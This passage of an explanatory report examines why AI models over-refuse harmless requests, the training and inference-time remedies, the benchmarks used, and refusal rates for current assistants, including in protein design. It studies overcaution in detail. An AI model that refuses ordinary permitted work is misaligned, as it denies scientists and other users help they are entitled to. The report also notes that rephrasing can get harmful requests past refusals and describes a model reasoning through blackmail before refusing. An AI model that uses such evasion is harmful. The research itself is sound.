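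Kim and Kim argue that the stock refusal statement gives the model a shortcut. If nearly every harmful request leads to the same opening words, the model can do well in training by spotting a risky word and starting with "I'm sorry". A rationale depends more on what the user asked, so the model has to use more of the request to produce it. They examined which words most influenced the start of the model's reply on 79 XSTest prompts. After training on statements and rationales, an isolated risky word had the most influence in 48 cases. After training on rationales alone, this never happened, and in 78 cases the influential words were relevant to the prompt's meaning.

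Further experiments support this explanation:

- **A neutral opening.** Kim and Kim started every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" False refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. This suggests that much of the damage comes from repeating any fixed opening.
- **Varied statements.** Rotating among 15 differently worded refusal statements gave a false-refusal rate of 45%, which is better than one fixed statement but worse than none.
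- **Shorter rationales.** Cutting each rationale to its first sentence made little difference, so the benefit doesn't come from longer training answers.

The most direct test used five risky words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. In each run, the team added the refusal statement only to training answers whose requests contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. When the team chose any other word, the share stayed between 88% and 90%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team created the link and then observed its effect. The results were less clear for "money", where the share answered fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but also fell to 42% when it was any other word. There were only 50 test questions per word, so differences of a few points mean little.

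Removing the statement sometimes made the models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, it lowered the catch rate by 4 points for Llama and 6 points for Mistral 7B. Across four tests that included jailbreaks, however, removing it made almost no difference. Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on statements and rationales.

Kim and Kim also tried the method on much larger models. For Llama 3.1 70B, removing the statement cut false refusals on XSTest from 50% to 25% without lowering the catch rate. For Qwen2.5 72B, false refusals fell from 58% to 21%, and the catch rate fell by about 1 percentage point on each test.

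More safety data made the shortcut worse in the Llama 8B model trained on statements alone, which went from refusing 52% of safe XSTest prompts to refusing 84% as the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048. The model trained on rationales alone stayed at about 30%. However, *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, for models that reason before they answer, increasing the training set from 500 to 3,000 examples made over-refusal almost negligible without reducing safety. Those examples taught the model to assess how harmful a request was before responding. These results suggest that extra data reduces over-refusal if it teaches the model to judge the request, but increases it if it mainly repeats the same refusal.

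### Contrastive refinement

Some models refuse harmless requests even after training on similar requests with helpful answers. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trace this to how training examples affect one another. Each example produces a gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model's parameters to make the desired answer more likely. In Llama 2 7B, the gradients from harmful requests were similar to one another, so their effects added up, while those from harmless requests varied more.

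For a harmless request that sounds risky, the model's preference for refusing can be written as:

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

A small training step on harmful requests changes this preference by approximately:

change in m ≈ η ⟨g_refuse − g_answer, g_harmful⟩

Here η is the size of the step, and g_harmful is the combined gradient from the harmful requests. g_refuse is the gradient that would train the model to refuse the risky-sounding request, and g_answer is the one that would train it to answer. The angle brackets measure how closely two gradients align. Chen and colleagues found that g_harmful aligned more closely with g_refuse than with g_answer, which makes the change positive. Each step that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests therefore also tends to make it more likely to refuse the harmless, risky-sounding one, and the helpful examples have to counteract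 this.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect during training. The researchers tracked how likely a small Qwen model was to refuse three questions: one about getting rid of people the user dislikes, one about eliminating jobs at a company, and one about how hurricanes form. The probability of refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary requests like the hurricane question in the early and middle stages of safety training. The model also treated harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky as highly similar from the start, and standard safety training did little to separate them.

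Their remedy, contrastive refinement, trains the model to separate the two kinds of request before safety training. In the first stage, the model processes 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. Training pushes the two groups' internal representations apart at a middle layer and pulls representations within each group together, while the later layers stay fixed. The pairs that are hardest to tell apart get the strongest push. The second stage is ordinary safety training on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

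| Model | False refusals on OR-Bench, standard training | False refusals on OR-Bench, with refinement | Harmful prompts handled safely, standard training | Harmful prompts handled safely, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 17% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 29% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 15% | 93% | 91% |

For the two larger models, false refusals fell by more than half while safety fell by only 1 or 2 points. The smallest model improved on both. The table uses OR-Bench because the first stage trains on XSTest's prompts, which makes gains on XSTest less meaningful.

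The separate stage also did better than adding the XSTest prompts, paired with helpful answers, to ordinary safety training. Adding them this way cut Qwen 7B's false refusals on OR-Bench from 66% to 47% but left Llama's at 41%.

However, refinement can make a model less capable. Llama's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, another question-answering test. An automated judge preferred the refined model's answers to the standard model's in only 46% of comparisons. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no explicit way to protect what the model already knows. Users might therefore get fewer refusals but slightly worse answers.

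Chen and colleagues combine a similar contrastive step with a change to the gradients. When the model trains on a harmless request that sounds risky, they remove the part of its gradient that lies along the directions shared by harmful requests. They leave the gradients from harmful requests unchanged to preserve the safety training. They report relative improvements over the next-best method of up to 14% in reducing over-refusal and up to 1.2% in safety. These are the largest gains across their tests, so the typical gain is smaller.

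### Reasoning through a harmful answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice that a risky-sounding request is harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has made beforehand. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The models rarely explored how to carry out a request, and when they did, their final answers tended to become harmful.

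Kim and Kumar trained a model to explore the harmful interpretation and then return to a safe answer. The idea is that working out what a harmful answer would involve helps the model see whether the user is really asking for one. Their method uses reinforcement learning with two separate rewards on harmful requests:

reasoning reward = the harm score of the reasoning, up to a maximum of 0.3

answer reward = 1 − the harm score of the answer

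An automated moderation tool assigns the harm scores, from 0 to 1. The cap of 0.3 keeps the model from getting more reward by making its reasoning increasingly harmful. On harmless requests, the model is rewarded for being helpful instead, which discourages it from refusing everything.

The two rewards have to apply to separate parts of the response. When Kim and Kumar applied their sum to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, including on harmless requests, and the answers became less helpful. They then tried training only on responses whose answers weren't yet fully safe, but the model stopped exploring harmful interpretations. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved both problems.

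The resulting model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar measured how often it resisted two kinds of jailbreak and how often it answered harmless but ambiguous prompts, and combined the two rates into one score. SEAR scored 0.930. The same base model scored 0.892 when they rewarded it only for answering harmful requests safely, and an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

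The combined score is a poor guide to whether over-refusal fell at an unchanged catch rate. It is a quadratic mean:

score = √[(defence rate² + compliance rate²) ÷ 2]

A model that refused everything would have a defence rate of 1 and a compliance rate of 0, and would still score 0.71. The formula also gives slightly higher scores to models whose two rates differ than to models with equal rates and the same average. A lead of 0.02 or 0.04 on this scale therefore doesn't by itself establish Kim and Kumar's conclusion that their method reduced over-refusal without compromising safety.

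A separate test gives better evidence on safety. Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text written by another model, then let the original model continue. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the version they rewarded only for safe answers. Qwen3 32B, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.75. SEAR therefore seems better at recovering from harmful reasoning, which is the method's purpose.

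A practical drawback of the method is that the model's reasoning can contain harmful material. In one example, SEAR worked through how to blackmail someone with explicit images before refusing to help. A company would have to hide or filter such text before showing users the model's reasoning.

### Changes made when the model is run

Developers can also reduce false refusals without retraining the model. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the OpenAI team behind safe completions) introduces a test called XSB to study this. It has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types, including figurative language, historical events and role-play. Each prompt is labelled with the words most likely to cause a refusal. For example, a model may refuse to explain the history of the Taliban because of the name alone.

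They first tested four open models and judged the replies by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that also handles images, refused about 27%, based on the breakdown by prompt type. It also refused the largest share of unsafe prompts, about 91%, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1. The differences in how often the models refuse safe prompts therefore partly reflect how readily they refuse prompts of any kind.

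A second test, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, such as a fantasy game or an ethics class, though many would be unsafe outside it. Refusals became more common as the conversations went on. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the prompts over the first five turns but 56% over all twenty. One possible reason is that the models received only their four most recent replies as context, which could leave out the scenario details that made later prompts acceptable.

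To reduce refusals, the team used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's output. It picked out the labelled trigger words with 82% accuracy. They then tried three remedies:

- **Ignoring a word.** An added instruction tells the model to ignore the trigger word.
- **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrites the request to avoid the trigger while keeping its meaning.
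- **Attention steering.** The system reduces the influence of the trigger word inside the model.

All three reduced false refusals but also made the models comply with more unsafe prompts. The table shows two of the four Llama models tested, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Remedy | False refusals, Llama 2 13B | Catch rate, Llama 2 13B | False refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Catch rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
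|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 71.5% | 8.4% | 31.5% |
| Ignoring a word | 7.9% | 69.5% | 7.0% | 29.0% |
| Rephrasing | 2.5% | 68.0% | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| Attention steering | 3.6% | 56.0% | 4.0% | 28.5% |

Rephrasing offers the best tradeoff. For Llama 2 13B, it removed about four-fifths of the false refusals and lowered the catch rate by 3.5 points. The model's d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.4, so it got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and didn't just refuse less overall. Rephrasing probably works because plainer wording keeps a harmless request harmless and usually doesn't hide the harm in a harmful one.

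Attention steering is riskier. On Llama 3 8B, it cut false refusals from 11.6% to 6.4%, but it also cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from 35% to 21.5%. The model's d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, fell slightly, from about 0.8 to 0.7, so making the model less likely to refuse all requests would have worked at least as well.

Rephrasing is also the easiest remedy for users to try. A programmer who gets a refusal when she asks how to kill a process can ask how to stop it instead. People with harmful aims can also rephrase their requests, which is one reason the catch rate falls.

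### How far do these results apply to deployed assistants?

The basic explanation probably applies to commercial assistants to some degree. Researchers have found signs of it in several families of models, and Kim and Kim found that refusal statements increased false refusals in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Companies have also trained their assistants on harmful requests followed by refusals, so similar shortcuts could form.

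The size of the improvements is much less likely to carry over to deployed models, because they already refuse fewer safe prompts. Kim and Kim tested the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta released for public use. It refused 15% of the safe prompts on XSTest and 18% on OKTest, and caught 93% and 96% of the prompts in the two harmful sets. Their best version of the same model refused 20% and 28% of the safe prompts, and caught 96% and 95% of the harmful ones. Meta's ordinary training had therefore produced fewer false refusals than the experimental remedy, at a similar level of safety. Kim and Kim caution that the companies don't disclose this training, so the comparison can't show what made the difference.

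Most of these experiments added a few hundred or a few thousand safety examples to a model with little or no safety training, whereas companies train their models in several stages. OpenAI's move to safe completions has also already changed the stock refusals that Kim and Kim identify as a cause of models refusing harmless requests. Their method might therefore help a small company training an open model for the first time more than it would help OpenAI.

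No team applied its remedy to a leading commercial assistant. Yuan, Nie and colleagues warn that closed systems may refuse for different reasons, and Lu and colleagues call for tests on larger models in industry. Rephrasing is the easiest remedy to check because it doesn't require access to a model's parameters. Testing the training methods would require the companies' cooperation.

Even if the remedies work on larger models, retraining an assistant won't stop a separate classifier from blocking harmless requests. A developer could try similar methods on the classifier, but some of those blocks are deliberate.

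Refusals of dual-use requests would also remain. A pharmacologist and a poisoner can ask about a toxin in the same words, and training on the text of requests cannot teach a model to tell them apart. Models can learn to answer most of the questions in XSTest and similar tests because a careful reader can recognise those questions as harmless from the wording.

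## How often do current assistants refuse harmless requests?

The refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests testers choose. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same prompts in August 2026. The models refused at most 3% of the safe prompts in XSTest, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. In everyday use, the rate is probably below 1% for most people and much higher for people who ask about biology or computer security.

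### How testers measure the rate

Testers measure how often a model refuses harmless requests by sending it prompts it should answer and counting the refusals. The measured rate can vary severalfold depending on who writes the prompts and how the tester recognises a refusal.

For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use figures of speech, such as making your wife explode with laughter. Others put a violent act in a harmless setting, such as building a weapon in the game Minecraft, or ask for private details about fictional characters. Two of the authors read each reply and marked it as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer. They agreed on 94% to 98% of replies, depending on the model.

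The most cautious model tested was Llama 2 with its original system prompt. It fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a harmless setting, including one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after this and other criticism. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts. Thirteen of those were about fictional characters, such as a request for James Bond's social security number.

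Many testers, including Xue and colleagues, search for stock refusal phrases because reading every reply is slow. On XSTest, this method put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, while hand-marking gave 6.4% for full refusals and 8.4% with partial ones included. One of the replies that phrase matching miscounted began with sympathy for the user's dead hamster. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including harmful ones, phrase matching gave a rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The rate based on the content of its replies was 20.9%. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to decline in conversational language, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the content-based rate was 11.5%.

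Jordan gets those rates by having two models from other companies judge each reply, and counts a reply as a refusal only if both models call it one. A person who marked a sample of the replies on which the judges agreed reached the same verdict as they did 91% of the time. In most of the errors, the judges had called an answer a refusal.

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that the larger Llama 3 model could answer nearly all of the test's 250 prompts. To build a bigger and harder test, they had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound risky but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and the researchers kept those that a majority judged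 safe.

This produced 80,000 safe prompts. About 1,000 of them, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models, form a hard subset. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts serves as a control.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families. On the hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the safe prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, GPT-4o 7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3%. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-refusal rate fell from 57% to 13% over three releases, but the last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Google's models became much safer, but their false-refusal rate rose from 10% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

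These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the hard subset consists of prompts that models had already refused. Cui and colleagues consider the full set a better guide to normal use. Claude 2.1 still refused 73% of the full set, but every prompt in it was rewritten from a toxic one.

Some of the "safe" prompts may also deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were still toxic, 1.8% of the final set would be toxic after the vote. They estimate that fewer than a tenth were toxic, so 1.8% is probably too high. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset contains. Toxic prompts are also the ones that several models are most likely to refuse, so any that remain are probably overrepresented in the hard subset.

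### Why a refusal rate alone can't rank models

Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing, combines the catch rate and the false-refusal rate in one number:

J = catch rate − false-refusal rate

A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random has a J of 0. The table gives J values calculated from the full refusals that Röttger and colleagues counted on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts as well as safe ones.

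| Model | False-refusal rate | Catch rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14.0% | 97.5% | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 with its original prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% | 0.62 |

Mistral 7B has the lowest false-refusal rate and the worst J. It answered nearly every safe prompt, but it also gave recipes for illegal drugs and detailed instructions for violent assault.

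J can also help a developer judge a change such as a new system prompt. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 points on safe ones, so its J fell by about 0.2. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and 10 points on safe ones, so its J rose by about 0.1.

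However, J weights the catch rate and the false-refusal rate equally. In real use, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a one-point change in the false-refusal rate affects many more people than a one-point change in the catch rate.

### When is tightening worth its cost?

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its developer tightens the refusals, with these invented results:

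| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95% | 99% |
| False-refusal rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| J | 0.945 | 0.970 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless requests refused | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |

After the change, the assistant stops only 4 more harmful requests and refuses about 15,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,750 for each additional harmful request stopped. J still goes up, which makes the change look like an improvement. On average, the assistant now refuses about 200 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, but this lower figure is misleading because the old setting already caught most of those harmful requests.

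To work out whether the change is worthwhile, let p be the share of requests that are harmful. Let B be the harm averted by stopping one harmful request, and K the cost of refusing one harmless request. Tightening raises the catch rate by ΔC and the false-refusal rate by ΔF. For N requests:

benefit = N × p × ΔC × B

cost = N × (1 − p) × ΔF × K

The benefit exceeds the cost when:

B ÷ K > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [ΔF ÷ ΔC]

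In the example, (1 − p) ÷ p is 9,999 and ΔF ÷ ΔC is 0.015 ÷ 0.04, or 0.375. Their product is about 3,750. The developer should tighten only if stopping one harmful request is worth more than avoiding 3,750 false refusals.

If a false refusal takes two minutes of the user's time, 3,750 of them take 125 hours. That is far too much to prevent a rude poem about a colleague. But suppose the requests are for help with a weapon, and one answer in 100,000 would lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people and wouldn't otherwise happen. Stopping one such request then prevents 0.01 deaths on average, which most people would consider well worth 125 hours of inconvenience spread across many users.

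B counts only the harm that the refusal prevents. If the user can rephrase the question or find the answer in a search engine, B may be close to zero even when the request is malicious. K also varies. A programmer may lose a few seconds, while someone who needs to know whether two medicines are dangerous together could lose much more.

J rises whenever ΔC is larger than ΔF. That is the right test only if B ÷ K equals (1 − p) ÷ p, so a developer who relies on J here assumes that stopping a harmful request is worth 9,999 times as much as avoiding a false refusal. This may be about right for some weapons requests, but it's a strange assumption to make for all of them.

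The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. The next table keeps the same changes in the two rates and varies only p.

| Harmful requests per million | Extra harmless refusals per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37,500 |
| 100 | 3,750 |
| 1,000 | 375 |
| 10,000 | 37 |

Stricter refusals are therefore much easier to justify on a topic where harmful requests are concentrated than across all traffic. If a developer's estimate of the number of harmful requests could be off by a factor of ten, so could its estimate of how many harmless users stricter refusals affect for each additional harmful request they catch.

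### Current models on the same prompts

Jordan's prompts, some harmless and some harmful, come from ten public test sets. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused in four of those sets. StrongREJECT contains only harmful prompts, so a high refusal rate there is good. The last column gives J, calculated from the StrongREJECT and OR-Bench rates.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | StrongREJECT | J |
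|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 0.88 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller of the two Google models, did best on this combination of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-lowest false-refusal rate on OR-Bench but ranked in the middle of the group on J because it refused fewer of the harmful prompts.

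The figures for Opus 5 include classifier blocks, while those for the other models cover only refusals that the model wrote. Across all 7,664 prompts, classifiers blocked 794 requests to Opus 5 and the model refused 790. If Jordan had counted only written refusals, Opus 5's rate on OR-Bench would have been 6.2%, the lowest of the six, instead of 23.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks across all the prompts. Counting them as refusals in each test set could raise both its catch rate and its false-refusal rate, so its place in the ranking is uncertain. The other models had few blocks or none.

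Each model got one attempt at each prompt, but this probably made little difference. When Jordan sent the refused prompts outside the harmful sets four more times, most models gave a mixture of answers and refusals on only about a tenth of them. The tests used the developer interface with a one-line system prompt, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both released newer models since.

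Results on XSTest have improved a lot since the older tests, but developers have had its prompts since 2023 and may have trained on them. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Anthropic's refusal rate fell from 91% for Claude 3 Opus to 24% for Opus 5, and Google's fell from 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that drop was almost guaranteed because Cui and colleagues picked prompts that models of the time refused. OpenAI's rate hasn't fallen (7% for GPT-4o and 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol), though the two studies judged refusals differently.

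### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Developers publish their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives one of the few pairs of rates that fit the formulas above. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused 0.06% of benign ones. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.27% of rule-breaking requests and refused 0.71% of benign ones.

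In testing, Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests about twelve times as often as Mythos Preview, but it scored slightly higher on J (0.986 to 0.978). If these rates held for a million requests, 100 of them harmful, Opus 4.6 would stop one or two more harmful requests than Mythos Preview and refuse about 6,500 more harmless ones. The real number of refusals would be lower, since the harmless test requests concern sensitive topics and most everyday requests don't.

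Nearly all of the difference in harmful responses came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. Anthropic had just added that category to its tests, and on the previous version the two models would probably have looked about equally safe. Results can therefore be hard to compare across system cards, even when they come from the same company.

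Comparing figures from different companies is even harder, because each company writes its own prompts, and the difficulty of the prompts affects refusal rates more than most differences between models do. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 0.3% of the safe prompts in one of Jordan's test sets and 26.3% in another. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic reported results for benign requests from both its standard test and a "higher-difficulty" test. A company that published only the results from the easier test would appear to have a better model.

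Companies also decide what counts as harmless according to their own policies. Refusing to write explicit fiction is a mistake if the company allows it and correct if the company forbids it. Results depend too on whether a company tests the model alone or with its classifiers running, which made almost a fourfold difference for Opus 5 on OR-Bench, and on whether it counts partial answers as refusals.

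A single refusal rate can be misleading, as the results for Claude Fable 5 show. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for the model on prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Outside testers got very different results on other kinds of tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the model handed about 8% of the tasks in its general test, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both sets of findings can be correct, because the model's classifiers blocked requests on topics that those parts of Anthropic's testing didn't cover.

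The two firms also scored switches to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, differently. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in its score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Yang and colleagues point out that the same over-refusal rate can mean very different experiences for users.

Those results are now out of date for biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August while continuing to bar dual-use work. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research content.

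Cybersecurity is moving less consistently in that direction. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Its September system card said the classifiers would produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but would still be more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more benign ones. Without the refusal rates for both kinds of request, an outsider can't calculate whether J rose or fell, let alone judge whether the improvement justified the additional benign refusals.

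OpenAI's results have the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a matching false-refusal rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from refusing more security questions of every kind.

A single model's refusal rate may depend on who is using it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. A request that fails on Fable may therefore succeed on Mythos.

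### Refusals in real traffic

Test prompts sound much riskier than most of what people ask. Cui and colleagues say they had to generate prompts because random samples of natural ones produce very few refusals.

Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, which is still the best figure from real use. At that rate, someone who sends ten requests a day would be blocked about once every 200 days, not counting refusals the model writes itself. If at most 100 requests in a million were dangerous, at least 400 of the 500 blocks per million would be mistakes.

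A more complete figure would require reading a large sample of refused conversations and deciding which were harmless. The models compared in *Section 8* all refused less than 1% of Anthropic's sensitive but benign prompts, which suggests that most people rarely get a false refusal. Those rates probably overstate the problem for a person who mostly wants help with emails and recipes.

Refusals can still be concentrated in a few subjects. Suppose 2% of harmless requests concern biology or security, and the assistant refuses 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The overall false-refusal rate is only about 0.15%, but two-thirds of the refusals fall on biology and security requests. A biologist who sends ten such requests a day would be refused about once every two days.

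## Whose legitimate requests are refused most?

Scientists who design proteins or study pathogens, and people who defend computer networks, face some of the highest refusal rates. Stating their profession often doesn't help, and with several models it makes a refusal more likely. Refusal rates also vary with the language of the request and, in political writing, with the government the user wants to criticise.

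### Protein design

The widest gaps between models appear in *RefusalBench*, which researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence ran in May 2026. It has no connection to a 2025 test of the same name, which concerns answers based on documents. The researchers gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, such as planning how to make a protein that binds tightly to another one. The requests come in 47 sets of three. Within each set the task stays the same and only the target changes:

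- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity flags, such as EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that laboratories handle under high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from one of the most dangerous or tightly regulated pathogens.

Refusal rates across all prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The benign prompts are the best measure of over-refusal because nothing about their targets justifies a refusal. Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77%, and GPT-5.5 refused 58%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the other 13 models refused 6% or less.

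The strongest predictor of a refusal was whether the request went through Anthropic's service. Anthropic's four models refused 44% of benign prompts, compared with 13% for the other models, and 100% of dual-use prompts, compared with 25%. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service. Because the comparison includes only four Anthropic models, the plausible range runs from about 6 to 78 times. The region where a developer is based had no detectable effect, but with only one European model in the test, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

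The researchers attribute the gap to Anthropic's whole access route, meaning the model and any filters around it. A follow-up test with different system prompts is consistent with this explanation. Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing no prompts to refusing 87% of them when the system prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 81% and 87% under every system prompt, as would be expected if a separate filter caused most of the refusals. The researchers also note that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carry the reason code "safety policy", but this adds little evidence because they assigned that code automatically to filtered replies.

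Refusal rates also depend on the kind of work. On benign targets, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 34% of requests to design a binding protein, and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Someone who designs new proteins is therefore refused much more often than someone who studies existing ones. GPT-5.5, by contrast, refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts, which the researchers had included as a control because they expected almost no refusals.

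### A stricter release and a lower J

*RefusalBench* covered three successive versions of Claude Opus, and the researchers later added a fourth to its *RefusalBench* online table.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 33% | 33% | 77% | 57% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 92% | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
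| J | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

J, the catch rate minus the false-refusal rate, fell by 65% with Opus 4.7. The model already refused every dual-use prompt, so making it stricter could only add refusals of other prompts. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were benign. The change might still have made the model harder to jailbreak, but the test didn't measure that. Opus 4.8 reversed a little under half of the drop in J, although the researchers had to replace two of the three judging models before testing it.

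J also depends on which requests are counted as deserving a refusal, and the dual-use prompts are a questionable choice. They all have a legitimate research context, and a protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote. Counting refusals of these prompts as correct gives a model credit for turning away people who develop treatments.

The researchers therefore report a second version of J, based on 15 openly harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 on the first version and 0.92 on the second, because it answers dual-use researchers but refuses nearly all the openly harmful requests. Opus 4.7 scores 0.23 on both because it refuses benign prompts.

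A yes-or-no score also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts and fully answered 16%. On 64%, it worked on the task but left out substantive parts and added caveats. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth.

These partial answers could help or harm both safety and usefulness, depending on their content. An answer that omits only a dangerous step is a safe completion, but one that omits a harmless step wastes the scientist's time. An answer that gives the full protocol with a disclaimer may not protect anyone. The researchers haven't yet examined what the answers left out. Only about a third of the partial answers from these nine models mentioned a safety concern.

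### Biology questions

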